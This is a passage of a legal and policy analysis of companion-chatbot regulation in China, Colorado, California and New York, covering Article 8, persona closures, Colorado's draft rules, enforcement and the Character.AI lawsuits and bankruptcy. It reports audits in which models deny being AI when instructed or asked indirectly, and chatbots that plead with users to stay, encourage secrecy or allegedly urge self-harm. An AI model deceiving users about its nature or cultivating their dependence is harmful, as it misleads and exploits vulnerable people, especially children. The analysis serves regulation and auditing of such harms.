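Article 8 sets the standard on excessive catering. Its two published translations differ on whether catering, dependence and damaged relationships are one violation or three. *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, in the online law journal Just Security, gives a third reading, in which Article 8 forbids excessive catering that leads to either dependence or damaged relationships. A regulator would then have to prove the catering and only one of the two results.

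Article 8 also forbids operators from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their own interests. This clause should be easier to apply than the one on dependence, because there is a decision to examine. If a character weeps until the user buys it a $40 virtual ring, an inspector can find both the plea and the payment in the logs. Regulators still have to judge whether the purchase was unreasonable, but they don't have to work out when the user became dependent.

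The rule, the two-hour reminder in Article 18, is less exact than it looks. Latham & Watkins describe it as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence, but according to Just Security it applies to everyone. If Latham & Watkins are right, an operator has to identify dependent users before it can time their use, so the rule relies on the same judgment as the standard. A cautious operator can avoid the problem by reminding everybody.

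The ban, on virtual partners and relatives for minors, needs no proof of dependence at all.

Operators must also warn users about overdependence and file safety assessments with provincial regulators. These assessments cover matters such as users' ages and how long they use the service, but Just Security points out that dependence isn't a separate category. Officials who receive yearly figures on hours but none on dependence may come to judge dependence by hours. That test would be easy to apply but inaccurate. A widower who chats for three hours a day and still sees his family would look more dependent than a teenager who has dropped her friends for a 40-minute chat each night.

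More guidance may come. Fan Kefeng, a deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily in July that supporting standards still needed work. In the meantime, companies had to decide for themselves what Article 8 meant in practice.

### The persona closures

Before the Measures took effect, three of China's largest AI companies withdrew, or announced they would withdraw, user-made personas from their general assistants. These personas are characters with a name, a personality and a way of speaking. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew them on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same, and closed the feature around 15 July, after about ten days' notice. In March, Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users and Qwen around 166 million. Only some of them used personas, but Just Security estimates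 that millions had formed relationships with one.

Some users had modelled personas on dead relatives or partners. Others had talked to the same companion every day for two years and thought of it as a lover. On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned, others were angry, and some parents of small children were relieved.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which consists mainly of persona chat. Many smaller apps carried on as before. People in China could therefore still have an AI companion after 15 July, though often in a different app and without the character they knew.

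The Measures require operators to warn users before ending a service, but the summary by Latham & Watkins mentions no minimum period. Ten days' notice is very little for somebody who has been talking to a copy of a late husband. A fixed rule of 90 days' notice, with an exception for features that are causing serious harm, would have worked well here because it would have put little burden on operators and given users time to prepare. The Measures do give users a right to copy their chat history, so they could at least keep a record.

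### Did vague wording cause the closures?

The closures went further than any clear prohibition required. The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, and Article 8 forbids only excessive catering to users, so an adult in China may still have a virtual wife. But all three companies removed user-made personas for everyone. This looks like the caution that Korobkin expects from people who can't tell exactly what the law forbids.

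The companies probably removed personas from their main assistants to keep them outside the Measures altogether. The Measures cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction and exclude work assistants and question-and-answer tools. An assistant without personas has a good claim to the exclusion, while one with them needs a safety assessment, a special mode for minors, parental controls and a procedure for contacting a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. Removing personas would save that expense even if Article 8 were perfectly precise. Fear of Article 8's wording is a weaker explanation, because the article also applies to Maoxiang, and sending users to an app built around personas would have increased ByteDance's risk.

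Vagueness still played a part, but more in the law's definition of what it covers than in Article 8. Just Security calls the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" murky and notes that all three companies handled the uncertainty in roughly the same way, by removing characters that existed only for companionship. That let them be fairly sure that what remained was a tool.

The ban for minors may also have contributed. Chinese apps can check users against a phone or identity number, but children get round this by registering with an adult's. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't be certain that no fifteen-year-old has created an AI boyfriend, especially when users write the personas themselves. The ban is clear, but a company that can't reliably identify minors may find it safest to withdraw the feature from adults as well.

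Fear of fines explains very little of Doubao's decision to withdraw its characters, since the Measures' own fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins. But officials can also suspend a service, and app stores can remove it. For Doubao, losing the whole app would be far worse than losing one feature. A small companion app has no other business to protect, so it has less reason to withdraw its characters, even if it interprets the law as ByteDance does. It may also hope to go unnoticed.

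Officials may have told the large companies privately what they wanted. Just Security describes Chinese technology regulation as often starting with broad rules and settling the details through signals to companies and enforcement choices. Three similar closures in about two weeks would fit that pattern, but the companies could also have been copying one another.

The clearest sign of over-compliance is Maoxiang's mode for minors. According to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security, only four characters remain there: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. The law bans virtual partners, relatives and other "intimate relationships", so a detective or a talking dragon ought to be lawful. ByteDance may have removed such characters because it wasn't sure what counts as "intimate", or because four characters are easier to supervise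 than thousands.

None of this yet shows how officials interpret Article 8. The companies announced the closures before the law applied, and Just Security's account of the first weeks reports no penalty. Officials may still have acted, because the Measures let them summon a company's managers for an interview, which need not become public. Comparing how characters in Maoxiang and its rivals behaved before and after July would give better evidence. If the characters stopped acting jealous or begging users to stay, Article 8 probably had an effect that the closures don't show.

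### "Reasonable measures" in Colorado

Article 8 forbids a result, so disputes under it are about what happened to the user, whereas a duty to take reasonable measures is about the operator's precautions. An operator that tests its chatbot carefully can meet that duty even if the chatbot once tells a child to ignore her parents. An operator can also break the law by testing nothing, even before any child is hurt. Such a duty suits software whose outputs its makers can't fully predict.

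Tobey and colleagues compared companion chatbot laws in twelve states. All but New York and Rhode Island give minors extra protection, generally by requiring reasonable measures against harms that include manipulation and emotional dependence. Colorado has gone furthest in explaining what that means. Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance in the other states, so they think Colorado's final rules could influence regulators and courts elsewhere.

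Colorado Governor Polis signed House Bill 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, on 29 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. For users it knows to be minors, an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent any response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, gave three examples of such responses: an explicit claim to be human or sentient, a statement that simulates romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor. The Colorado House Democrats describe similar examples in the law as signed.

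Read literally, "simulates" covers a chatbot that pretends to depend on the user, as in "I can't get through the day without you". The more serious harm is a child who really does depend on the chatbot. The wording doesn't clearly cover a calm, attentive companion that never claims to need anybody but gradually replaces a child's friends. The Attorney General's proposed rules repeat "simulates" when they introduce the duty, but one of their factors is whether the operator monitored for responses that "stimulate" dependence. That may be a typo, but "stimulates" would fit the more serious harm much better.

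Sources also disagree on how strict the duty is. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), calls for "technically feasible" measures against simulated dependence. The proposed rules quote the act as requiring technically feasible measures only for sexual content and "reasonable" ones for dependence, and Tobey and colleagues read it the same way. *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), by Healthier Colorado, a group that campaigned for the act, treats "technically feasible" as a test that ignores cost, whereas an operator can argue that a reasonable measure must be affordable.

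### What the proposed rules pin down

The Colorado Attorney General chose to write rules about chatbots, which the act did not require, so that operators would know their obligations, according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). The Attorney General filed the proposal on 11 August, together with rules for a separate law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing.

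To judge whether an operator took reasonable measures against dependence, the department would ask whether it regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The draft lists six things that the tests should try to catch:

- suggesting that the user is talking to a human;
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult;
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults, or to put the chatbot before real support;
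- encouraging a minor to keep the conversations secret;
- presenting itself as the child's main or only relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child;
- using loneliness, abandonment, guilt or distress to keep the child talking.

The department would also ask whether the safeguards still worked after the operator updated the model, whether the operator monitored real conversations and acted on users' reports, and whether it promptly fixed the problems it found.

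This is a large improvement on the statute. An engineer who reads "simulates emotional dependence" doesn't know where to begin, while one who reads the list can start writing test conversations the same afternoon. Other parts of the draft are more exact still:

| Subject | What the statute requires for minors | What the August draft adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Six scenarios to test, monitoring and prompt repair | How often a chatbot may fail |
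| Rewards | No points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement | Examples such as badges, leaderboards and login streaks | Whether a predictable reward is lawful |
| Memory | Control over whether the chatbot remembers earlier sessions | Memory off by default | Very little |
| Age checks | Commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods | A user's own word isn't enough, and an official ID can't be the only option | Which error rates are acceptable |
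| Notice on a screen | Clear and conspicuous | Always visible, in type at least as large as any other on the interface | Very little |

Examples can add doubt about what is lawful, as login streaks show. The statute forbids only rewards at unpredictable intervals, but the draft counts streaks among "points or similar rewards". A badge for logging in seven days in a row comes at a predictable time, so an operator could argue that its streak is lawful.

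The most important gap in the draft's treatment of dependence is that it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, which was also the main gap under the bans on what a chatbot could do. If a chatbot encourages secrecy in 20 of 10,000 test conversations and retraining cuts that to five, the draft doesn't indicate whether five is low enough, or whether the operator should have kept the chatbot away from minors until the count reached zero.

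The six scenarios also concern crude manipulation. The moderately friendly style that produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could avoid all six. Elsewhere, the draft includes factors that come closer to the real problem, namely whether a product has features that raise emotional intensity from one session to the next or encourage users to return for reassurance. But these factors only determine whether certain products, such as educational tools, lose an exemption. Adding them to the main duty would be a simple change.

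The draft gives few examples where operators need them most. It includes sample letters from landlords, lenders and schools for automated decisions, but no sample conversations for dependence. When the Future of Privacy Forum asked for worked examples of chatbots confined to a narrow topic, it already considered billing questions and appointments easy cases. The draft confirms those two and adds purchase updates, but it leaves tutors and workplace assistants unresolved.

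Colorado would also require an annual report, with figures on crisis referrals, mistaken age estimates and sexual content shown to minors. On dependence, operators would only have to describe their methods in general terms. As with the Chinese assessment, officials would therefore learn much more about things that are easy to count than about the harm named in the standard. Precise rules can also contain mistakes, as in the August draft, which requires operators to file their first report by 1 July 2027 even though that report must cover all of 2027.

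### The October hearing

The rules were still a draft when the Colorado Department of Law held its hearing on 26 October. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, the department's official statement of reasons, had warned that comments could lead to significant changes. A revised version, dated 6 October, responded to some of the first comments. Crenshaw called several of the revisions constructive but still wanted more time. The Chamber of Commerce asked that no duty under the rules apply until twelve months after the final text appears.

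In the letter accompanying the revised draft, the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and that the department neither defined such violations nor gave examples. The promise is itself an open standard about how officials will enforce another open standard. Under it, an operator that tests honestly and makes a mistake has little to fear, but a lawyer can't tell a client that the risk is zero. The Chamber suggested writing the promise into the rules, which would at least let a company rely on it in court.

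Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules instead, and an EPIC lawyer testified that many draft provisions would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. Much of this testimony concerned automated decisions, which are probably worth more money to the companies than chatbot personas.

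Seyfarth, a law firm, observed in August that the proposal adds operational duties that are not in the statute. Making a standard more definite means adding duties like these. Nobody could have inferred from "reasonable measures" that memory must be off by default for minors. If the Attorney General adopts that default, operators will gain certainty but lose the freedom to argue that another safeguard would have been just as good.

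### California's fixed defaults and written risk assessments

In September 2026, less than a year after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, California enacted Adam's Law (SB 1119). The vetoed bill's test was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing, while the new law focuses more on what its operator has done. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, operators of companion chatbots available to children must document risk assessments, check ages, publish a child safety policy, restrict advertising and the use of data, and set defaults that only a parent can change. The law also provides for audits.

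The defaults are rules, because an inspector can open an account as a thirteen-year-old and check the settings. Since parents can change them, they are milder than a ban. Colorado's draft would likewise turn memory off for minors, but the act lets minors manage their own settings, so a fifteen-year-old could turn it back on in a few seconds. The children most attached to a chatbot have the strongest reason to do so. California's version relies on parents, so it protects those children better if their parents pay attention, but does little if their parents approve every request.

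Before anyone is harmed, a written risk assessment makes the operator state, at least in part, what the open standard requires of it. Suppose an operator writes that its characters may become a child's main source of comfort and that it will therefore limit late-night conversations. If it never introduces the limit, a regulator can use the assessment as evidence against it. This removes much of the usual argument about what the operator could have foreseen.

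The weakness is that the operator assesses its own product. It may describe only the risks it has already solved, and lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible about the rest. An auditor can detect these omissions only by testing the chatbot and comparing the results with the assessment. An audit that confirms only that the document exists, is dated and mentions children will encourage better paperwork but won't reveal what the operator left out.

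### Safe harbours and presumptions

A safe harbour makes part of a standard predictable, because an operator knows that taking the listed steps protects it. A presumption is weaker, because an operator that takes the listed steps is assumed to have met the standard, but the other side can still prove otherwise.

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, took this approach. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it gave a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care to developers that met its specific requirements and the Attorney General's rules. The legislature replaced the law in 2026 and dropped the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the state never implemented the old law, so nobody learned whether the presumption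 would have worked.

The chatbot rules contain nothing as helpful for operators. The six scenarios are factors that the department "will consider", along with anything else it thinks relevant, so an operator can do well on all six and still be found to have broken the rules. The closest thing to a safe harbour is a list of generally accepted ways to check age, including methods that satisfy an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566. These methods must meet nine further conditions, some of which are themselves open standards. An operator can match an ID card to a live photo, for example, but must also offer another option.

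The danger of a safe harbour is that operators will take only the listed precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those precautions prevent 60 of every 100 harmful conversations, while under an open duty alone careful operators prevent 80 and careless ones 20. After lawmakers add the safe harbour, careless operators rise to 60 because the list is cheap and clear to follow, and careful operators fall to 60 because extra work no longer protects them from liability.

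If each operator has about the same number of conversations, the safe harbour helps only when fewer than two thirds of operators were careful to begin with. If half were careful, the average under the open duty was 50, which the safe harbour improves on, but if four in five were, the average was 68, and the safe harbour makes children less safe. Lawmakers who distrust most of an industry should therefore favour safe harbours more than those who trust it, although companies usually argue for safe harbours by saying that they are responsible.

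A list also becomes outdated. If a safe harbour covered the six scenarios, a new technique for keeping children online would be lawful until officials added a seventh scenario. New York's list of banned features has the same problem. A rebuttable presumption reduces this problem, because a regulator could still win by showing that the operator knew about the new technique and did nothing.

Lawmakers can also set a presumption against the operator, as Colorado's August draft does in its rules on automated decisions. If a company denies somebody a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a human review of the decision is commercially reasonable, and the company has to prove otherwise. A chatbot rule could presume that an operator that never tested the six scenarios had failed to take reasonable measures. Passing the tests would not automatically protect an operator. In the invented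 example, the careless operators would rise to preventing 60 and the careful ones would still have a reason to prevent 80, so the average would be 70 if half of them were careful.

The drawback is that operators would know what they must do but not how much is enough. This would be hardest on small companies, which have to pay for the tests and still can't promise their investors that they are legally safe. A full safe harbour for operators below a certain size might be a fair exception, as long as the size limit applies to all of a company's apps combined.

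### Whether the standards gave operators certainty

Braithwaite expects broad principles to be more certain than rules where conduct is complex and changes fast, provided that regulators and companies keep talking. The Chinese closures give this view only limited support. Three competitors read a vague law and within weeks reached the same answer about how to keep their assistants outside it, but the companies behind smaller apps drew a different conclusion from the same text. The closures also give the designers of Maoxiang no guidance on how affectionate a character may be.

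Not all the rules in the Chinese law were clear either. Lawyers disagree about who must receive the two-hour reminder, which supports Braithwaite's doubts about rules. But this ambiguity is minor, because one more sentence in the law would settle it, unlike the meaning of "excessively".

Colorado is a better test of his theory because officials, companies and advocates have been arguing in public about what the standard means. In less than three months they moved from a phrase in a statute to six scenarios that an engineer can test. But they have discussed only the wording so far, and nobody has had to apply the standard to a real conversation. The department could cheaply find out how much certainty it has created by using Diver's test, in which people judge the same cases, to compare compliance staff who have read the rules with others who haven't. If those who had read the rules agreed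 with each other no more than the others did, the department should add examples before adding more factors.

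## Enforcement and court challenges

Colorado's officials have spent months drafting chatbot rules, but operators will learn what the rules mean only when someone accuses an operator of breaking them. The accuser must find out what the chatbot did, prove that the law forbids it, and persuade a regulator or court to order a remedy. This is much easier when an operator has omitted a required notice than when a chatbot has fostered an unhealthy attachment.

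### A missing notice

New York law requires companion apps to show a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours. If someone tells the attorney general that an app never shows it, an investigator can open an account and record the screen while chatting for a little over three hours. If no notice appears, the recording is strong evidence of a violation, and the investigator can collect it in one afternoon without an expert.

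The company may answer that the investigator hit a bug, used an old version of the app or was in an experiment that hid the notice from a few users. The attorney general can check by demanding the code and the logs, which also show how many other users saw no notice. Many companies would probably settle at that point. If the case reaches a judge, New York's law allows the judge to order the company to comply and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day.

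Enforcing California's break reminder rule requires more proof, because the operator must know that the user is a minor. An investigator can give the operator that knowledge by entering a birth date that makes her fourteen. For real children, the evidence of what the operator knew is in the company's files, perhaps in an age estimate or an email to customer support that mentions school.

### A chatbot that claims to be human

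A false claim to be human is harder to catch than a missing disclosure banner, because a chatbot may admit to being AI in one conversation and deny it in another. If a companion chatbot falsely claims to be human in 1% of its answers to the question, an investigator who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing a false answer, and must ask about 300 times for a 95% chance.

The wording of the question matters too, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *RealityTest* (2026). In its survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then described similar situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out, collecting 3,152 typed or spoken questions in five languages. They put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models,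 which they had given roles such as a bank's service agent or an AI companion. Another model sorted the replies into admissions, evasions and claims to be human.

The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases and the speech models in 10% to 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so a developer can apparently change this behaviour substantially. For text, the phrasing of the question explained 26% of the variation and the model only 18%. An investigator who always types "Are you an AI?" could therefore approve a chatbot that regularly misleads people who word the question differently.

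Only 31% of the participants asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked indirect questions, such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" The GUARD Act bill would forbid deceptive answers "when asked", which doesn't clearly cover a persona that claims to have been married for six years.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions. They repeated each combination ten times because a model's answer to the same question can vary. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen models roles such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that acknowledged being AI.

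| Audit | No role | Assigned a role | Ordered to hide being AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest*, six of the best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Gausen and colleagues, text models | Almost 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% |
| Diep, open-weight models | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |

These rates are evidence of how easily an operator can make a model hide what it is, but they do not measure how often operators break the law. All three audits count an evasive reply against the model, though such a reply may not amount to a claim to be human, and Diep never asked the models outright whether they were AI. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, while a real app adds its own instructions and perhaps a filter.

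Investigators normally cannot see an operator's instructions to its model from the chat window, so they have to demand them. In the *RealityTest* experiments, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was AI fell from close to 90% to below 5% after it was given a one-sentence instruction never to say so. If investigators found such an instruction in a company's files, the company could hardly argue that it had taken reasonable measures against false claims.

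Diep also found that adding a line to the neurosurgeon's instructions about answering honestly if asked about its true nature raised acknowledgements from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised them only to 26.2%. The added line isn't enough to meet an absolute ban, but an operator that never tried such a simple measure would struggle to defend its precautions.

Investigators need to record the date, the app version and the whole conversation, since the operator may have replaced the model before trial. The Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) notes that the circumstances behind the transcripts filed in the state's lawsuit are unclear. If an investigator steered a chatbot towards a harmful answer, the company will argue that no ordinary user would have received it.

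State attorneys general included a scripted chatbot conversation in a filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In it, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Such a promise is good evidence because anyone can compare it with what the company does with its data.

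### A design that induces dependence

Suppose a father complains that his fifteen-year-old daughter has dropped her friends and spends every evening with an AI companion. An investigator can tell the same character "I have to leave for dinner" 500 times and count how often it pleads with the user to stay. The count measures how the character behaves, but doesn't establish that this behavior made anyone dependent.

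Longer tests are possible. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots by having an AI play 30 kinds of vulnerable user. It ran each pairing three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Three runs can expose a chatbot that usually behaves badly, but a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten has only a 27% chance of appearing at least once. Ten exchanges are also far too few for dependence to develop.

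*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and estimated how each replies when a user is vulnerable. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to keep asking questions and stay present. The researchers think shallow audits miss such patterns. A regulator would still have to decide whether a chatbot that stays present is comforting a lonely person or making it harder for them to leave.

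The company probably holds the strongest evidence. Operators routinely compare versions of a feature on different groups of users, and one may have found that a pleading farewell keeps teenagers in the app for another 20 minutes. That result would prove both the effect and the company's knowledge of it. Usage records, complaints and staff messages can provide further evidence. The daughter's chat history would also be very important, though she may not want strangers to read it.

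The company's psychologist may then testify that the girl was withdrawing from her friends before she installed the app, while the state's psychologist may testify that the app made it worse. Research on averages can't settle what happened to one child. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) acknowledge in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that even the worst known incidents don't prove a general causal link, though they treat these cases as warnings of plausible ways in which companions do serious harm. A duty to take reasonable measures, like Colorado's, avoids much of this dispute, but China's Article 8 does not.

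Varying output causes a different problem here than with false claims to be human. No single reply is the violation, and nobody can reproduce the daughter's year of conversations with the chatbot, because the model would respond differently each time. An expert can only sample how the product responds to users like her.

If the state wins, the judge has to write an order. American federal courts must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids, so "stop inducing dependence" would be too vague. In 2018, in *LabMD v. FTC*, a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because no court could tell whether the laboratory had obeyed. An order against the companion app would have to turn the standard into a short list of rules for one company, such as bans on pleading with users who say goodbye and on sending notifications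 after ten at night.

### Enforcers and penalties

According to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), most state chatbot bills rely on the attorney general and civil penalties, and a smaller but significant group adds a private right of action. Some older laws, like SB 1001, don't name an enforcer. Europe and China rely mainly on regulators.

| Enforcer | Main ways of finding violations | Main sanctions |
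|---|---|---|
| New York attorney general, under the AI companion law | Complaints, test accounts, demands for records | Up to $15,000 a day; court order |
| Kentucky attorney general, under general consumer law | The same | $2,000 per wilful violation; court order; surrender of profits |
| Users, under California's SB 243 | Their own experience, then the company's files during the lawsuit | $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater; legal fees; court order |
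| EU market surveillance authorities | Complaints, demands for documents, undercover testing | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Chinese regulators | Safety assessments that operators must file, interviews with managers | Up to 200,000 yuan; suspension of the service |

European authorities are well placed to test chatbots, because EU product law lets them obtain samples under a false identity. The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

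SB 243 gives users a strong incentive to sue, since the company pays their lawyers if they win, but only people injured by a violation may sue. A boy who never got his three-hour reminder can easily prove the violation, but he will lose unless he also proves that the missing reminder harmed him. The injury requirement therefore brings back the question of causation that the reminder rule was meant to avoid. New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that link between violation and harm.

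Fines per violation suit rules because a rule defines what counts as one violation. If an app fails to remind 2,000 known minors on each of 30 evenings, it misses 60,000 reminders, and at $1,000 each the fine is $60,000,000. Had the operator repaired the fault after the first evening, the fine would have been $2,000,000, so the penalty grows with the number of children affected and rewards a quick repair. Dependence can't be counted this way, because if a teenager exchanged 20,000 messages with a companion over a year, the operator may have committed one violation or 20,000, and the fine could be $1,000 or $20,000,000. For a standard, a fine set as a percentage of turnover or compensation for actual harm makes more sense.

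Per-violation penalties can also add up to absurdly large totals when software repeats one mistake. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a company had made about 1.85 million unlawful automated calls, which came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 each. In 2022 an appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally severe. A chatbot law could avoid such disputes by capping the total penalty for a single fault that the operator promptly reports and repairs.

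### Cases without a chatbot statute

American courts and officials began dealing with companion chatbots before any law mentioned them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims were based on ordinary law about defective products, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

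In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A jury might therefore have had to decide whether a humanlike design can be defective, which is as open a standard as any in the new statutes. The parties settled in January 2026, and the federal court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*, reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements gave families a remedy sooner than trials would have, but left operators without a verdict to learn from.

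Kentucky sued the company and its founders the same month. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) calls the chatbots "defective by design" because they imitate people and hide the line between fiction and reality. It cites company marketing that praised the characters as "good at pretending to be real". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state also accuses the company of not disclosing that its chatbots could claim to be real when talking to children. Consumer law thus already covers a false claim to be human, but the state has to show that the practice was unfair or deceptive, whereas a statute could simply forbid it.

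The company may rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues that the law doesn't apply, because the company's own model writes the messages. The state also disclaims any federal claim to keep the case in its own courts. Florida won a similar argument in September 2026, when a federal judge returned its consumer protection suit against OpenAI to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

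Kentucky filed an unredacted version of its complaint on 7 October, with chat transcripts and a user's email to the company's help centre. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), a December blog post, lists five claims and mentions no ruling on them.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, five days after the unredacted complaint, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Several states had been investigating it since the Garcia lawsuit and had identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Within two days of the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general had filed a notice asking the court to protect users in any sale. They pointed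 out that a buyer could undo the company's restriction on minors' chats because it was voluntary.

After the bankruptcy, the dispute shifted from humanlike design to who would own the conversations. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set. By 24 November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the company had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the data included risk scores the company had assigned to some users. At the states' urging, the court ordered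 the appointment of an independent ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect privacy.

The states got part of what they wanted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with some legal claims, for $20 million. The new owner is not to receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

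The rule excluding minors is clear, but applying it depends on the ages in the company's records. Kentucky alleges that children avoided the company's age limit by entering false birth dates. If so, their conversations would go to the buyer along with those of adults.

Bankruptcy also weakens fines. A state can usually continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect any fine. At Kentucky's penalty of $2,000 per violation, about 26,000 violations would use up the two winning bids, which total a little over $52 million. An order that binds the new owner would do more for users than a large unpaid fine.

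In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of a violation. The orders cover internal records that outside testers can't see, but the Commission does not seem to have published any findings from them yet. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no reproducible framework for measuring how safely different companion apps behave under identical conditions.

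### Whether chatbot output is speech

The First Amendment limits U.S. government regulation of speech, so companies have strong reason to argue that chatbot output is speech. They can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected video games even though players help shape the story. They also argue that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. States reply that no person decides what the chatbot will say next.

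In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, but wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Other judges may well disagree with her, and a company could also argue that its choices in training the model are expressive.

No court seems to have decided yet whether a companion chatbot law is constitutional, so both sides have to argue from cases about other subjects. Some arguments apply whether or not chatbot output counts as protected speech. An operator that must display a notice can object that the state is compelling the operator's own speech, and anyone can object to a law that is too vague to follow.

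### Vagueness and open standards

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on groups whose conduct on the sidewalk was "annoying" to passers-by, because different things annoy different people. A year later, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, it upheld a ban on noise that disturbs a school in session, because people can judge what would disrupt a school by its normal activities.

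An operator would compare Colorado's ban on responses that simulate emotional dependence with the ban in *Coates*, since a cheerful goodnight message might mean nothing to one teenager and a great deal to another. The operator would add that courts review vague laws more strictly when they affect speech, because people who are unsure where the line is will say less than the law allows.

Colorado would cite *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, partly because a business can ask officials what a rule means. Courts have also for generations applied the duty to take reasonable care. Colorado's position would be stronger if it adopted its six test scenarios, since an operator would then have trouble claiming it didn't know what to look for.

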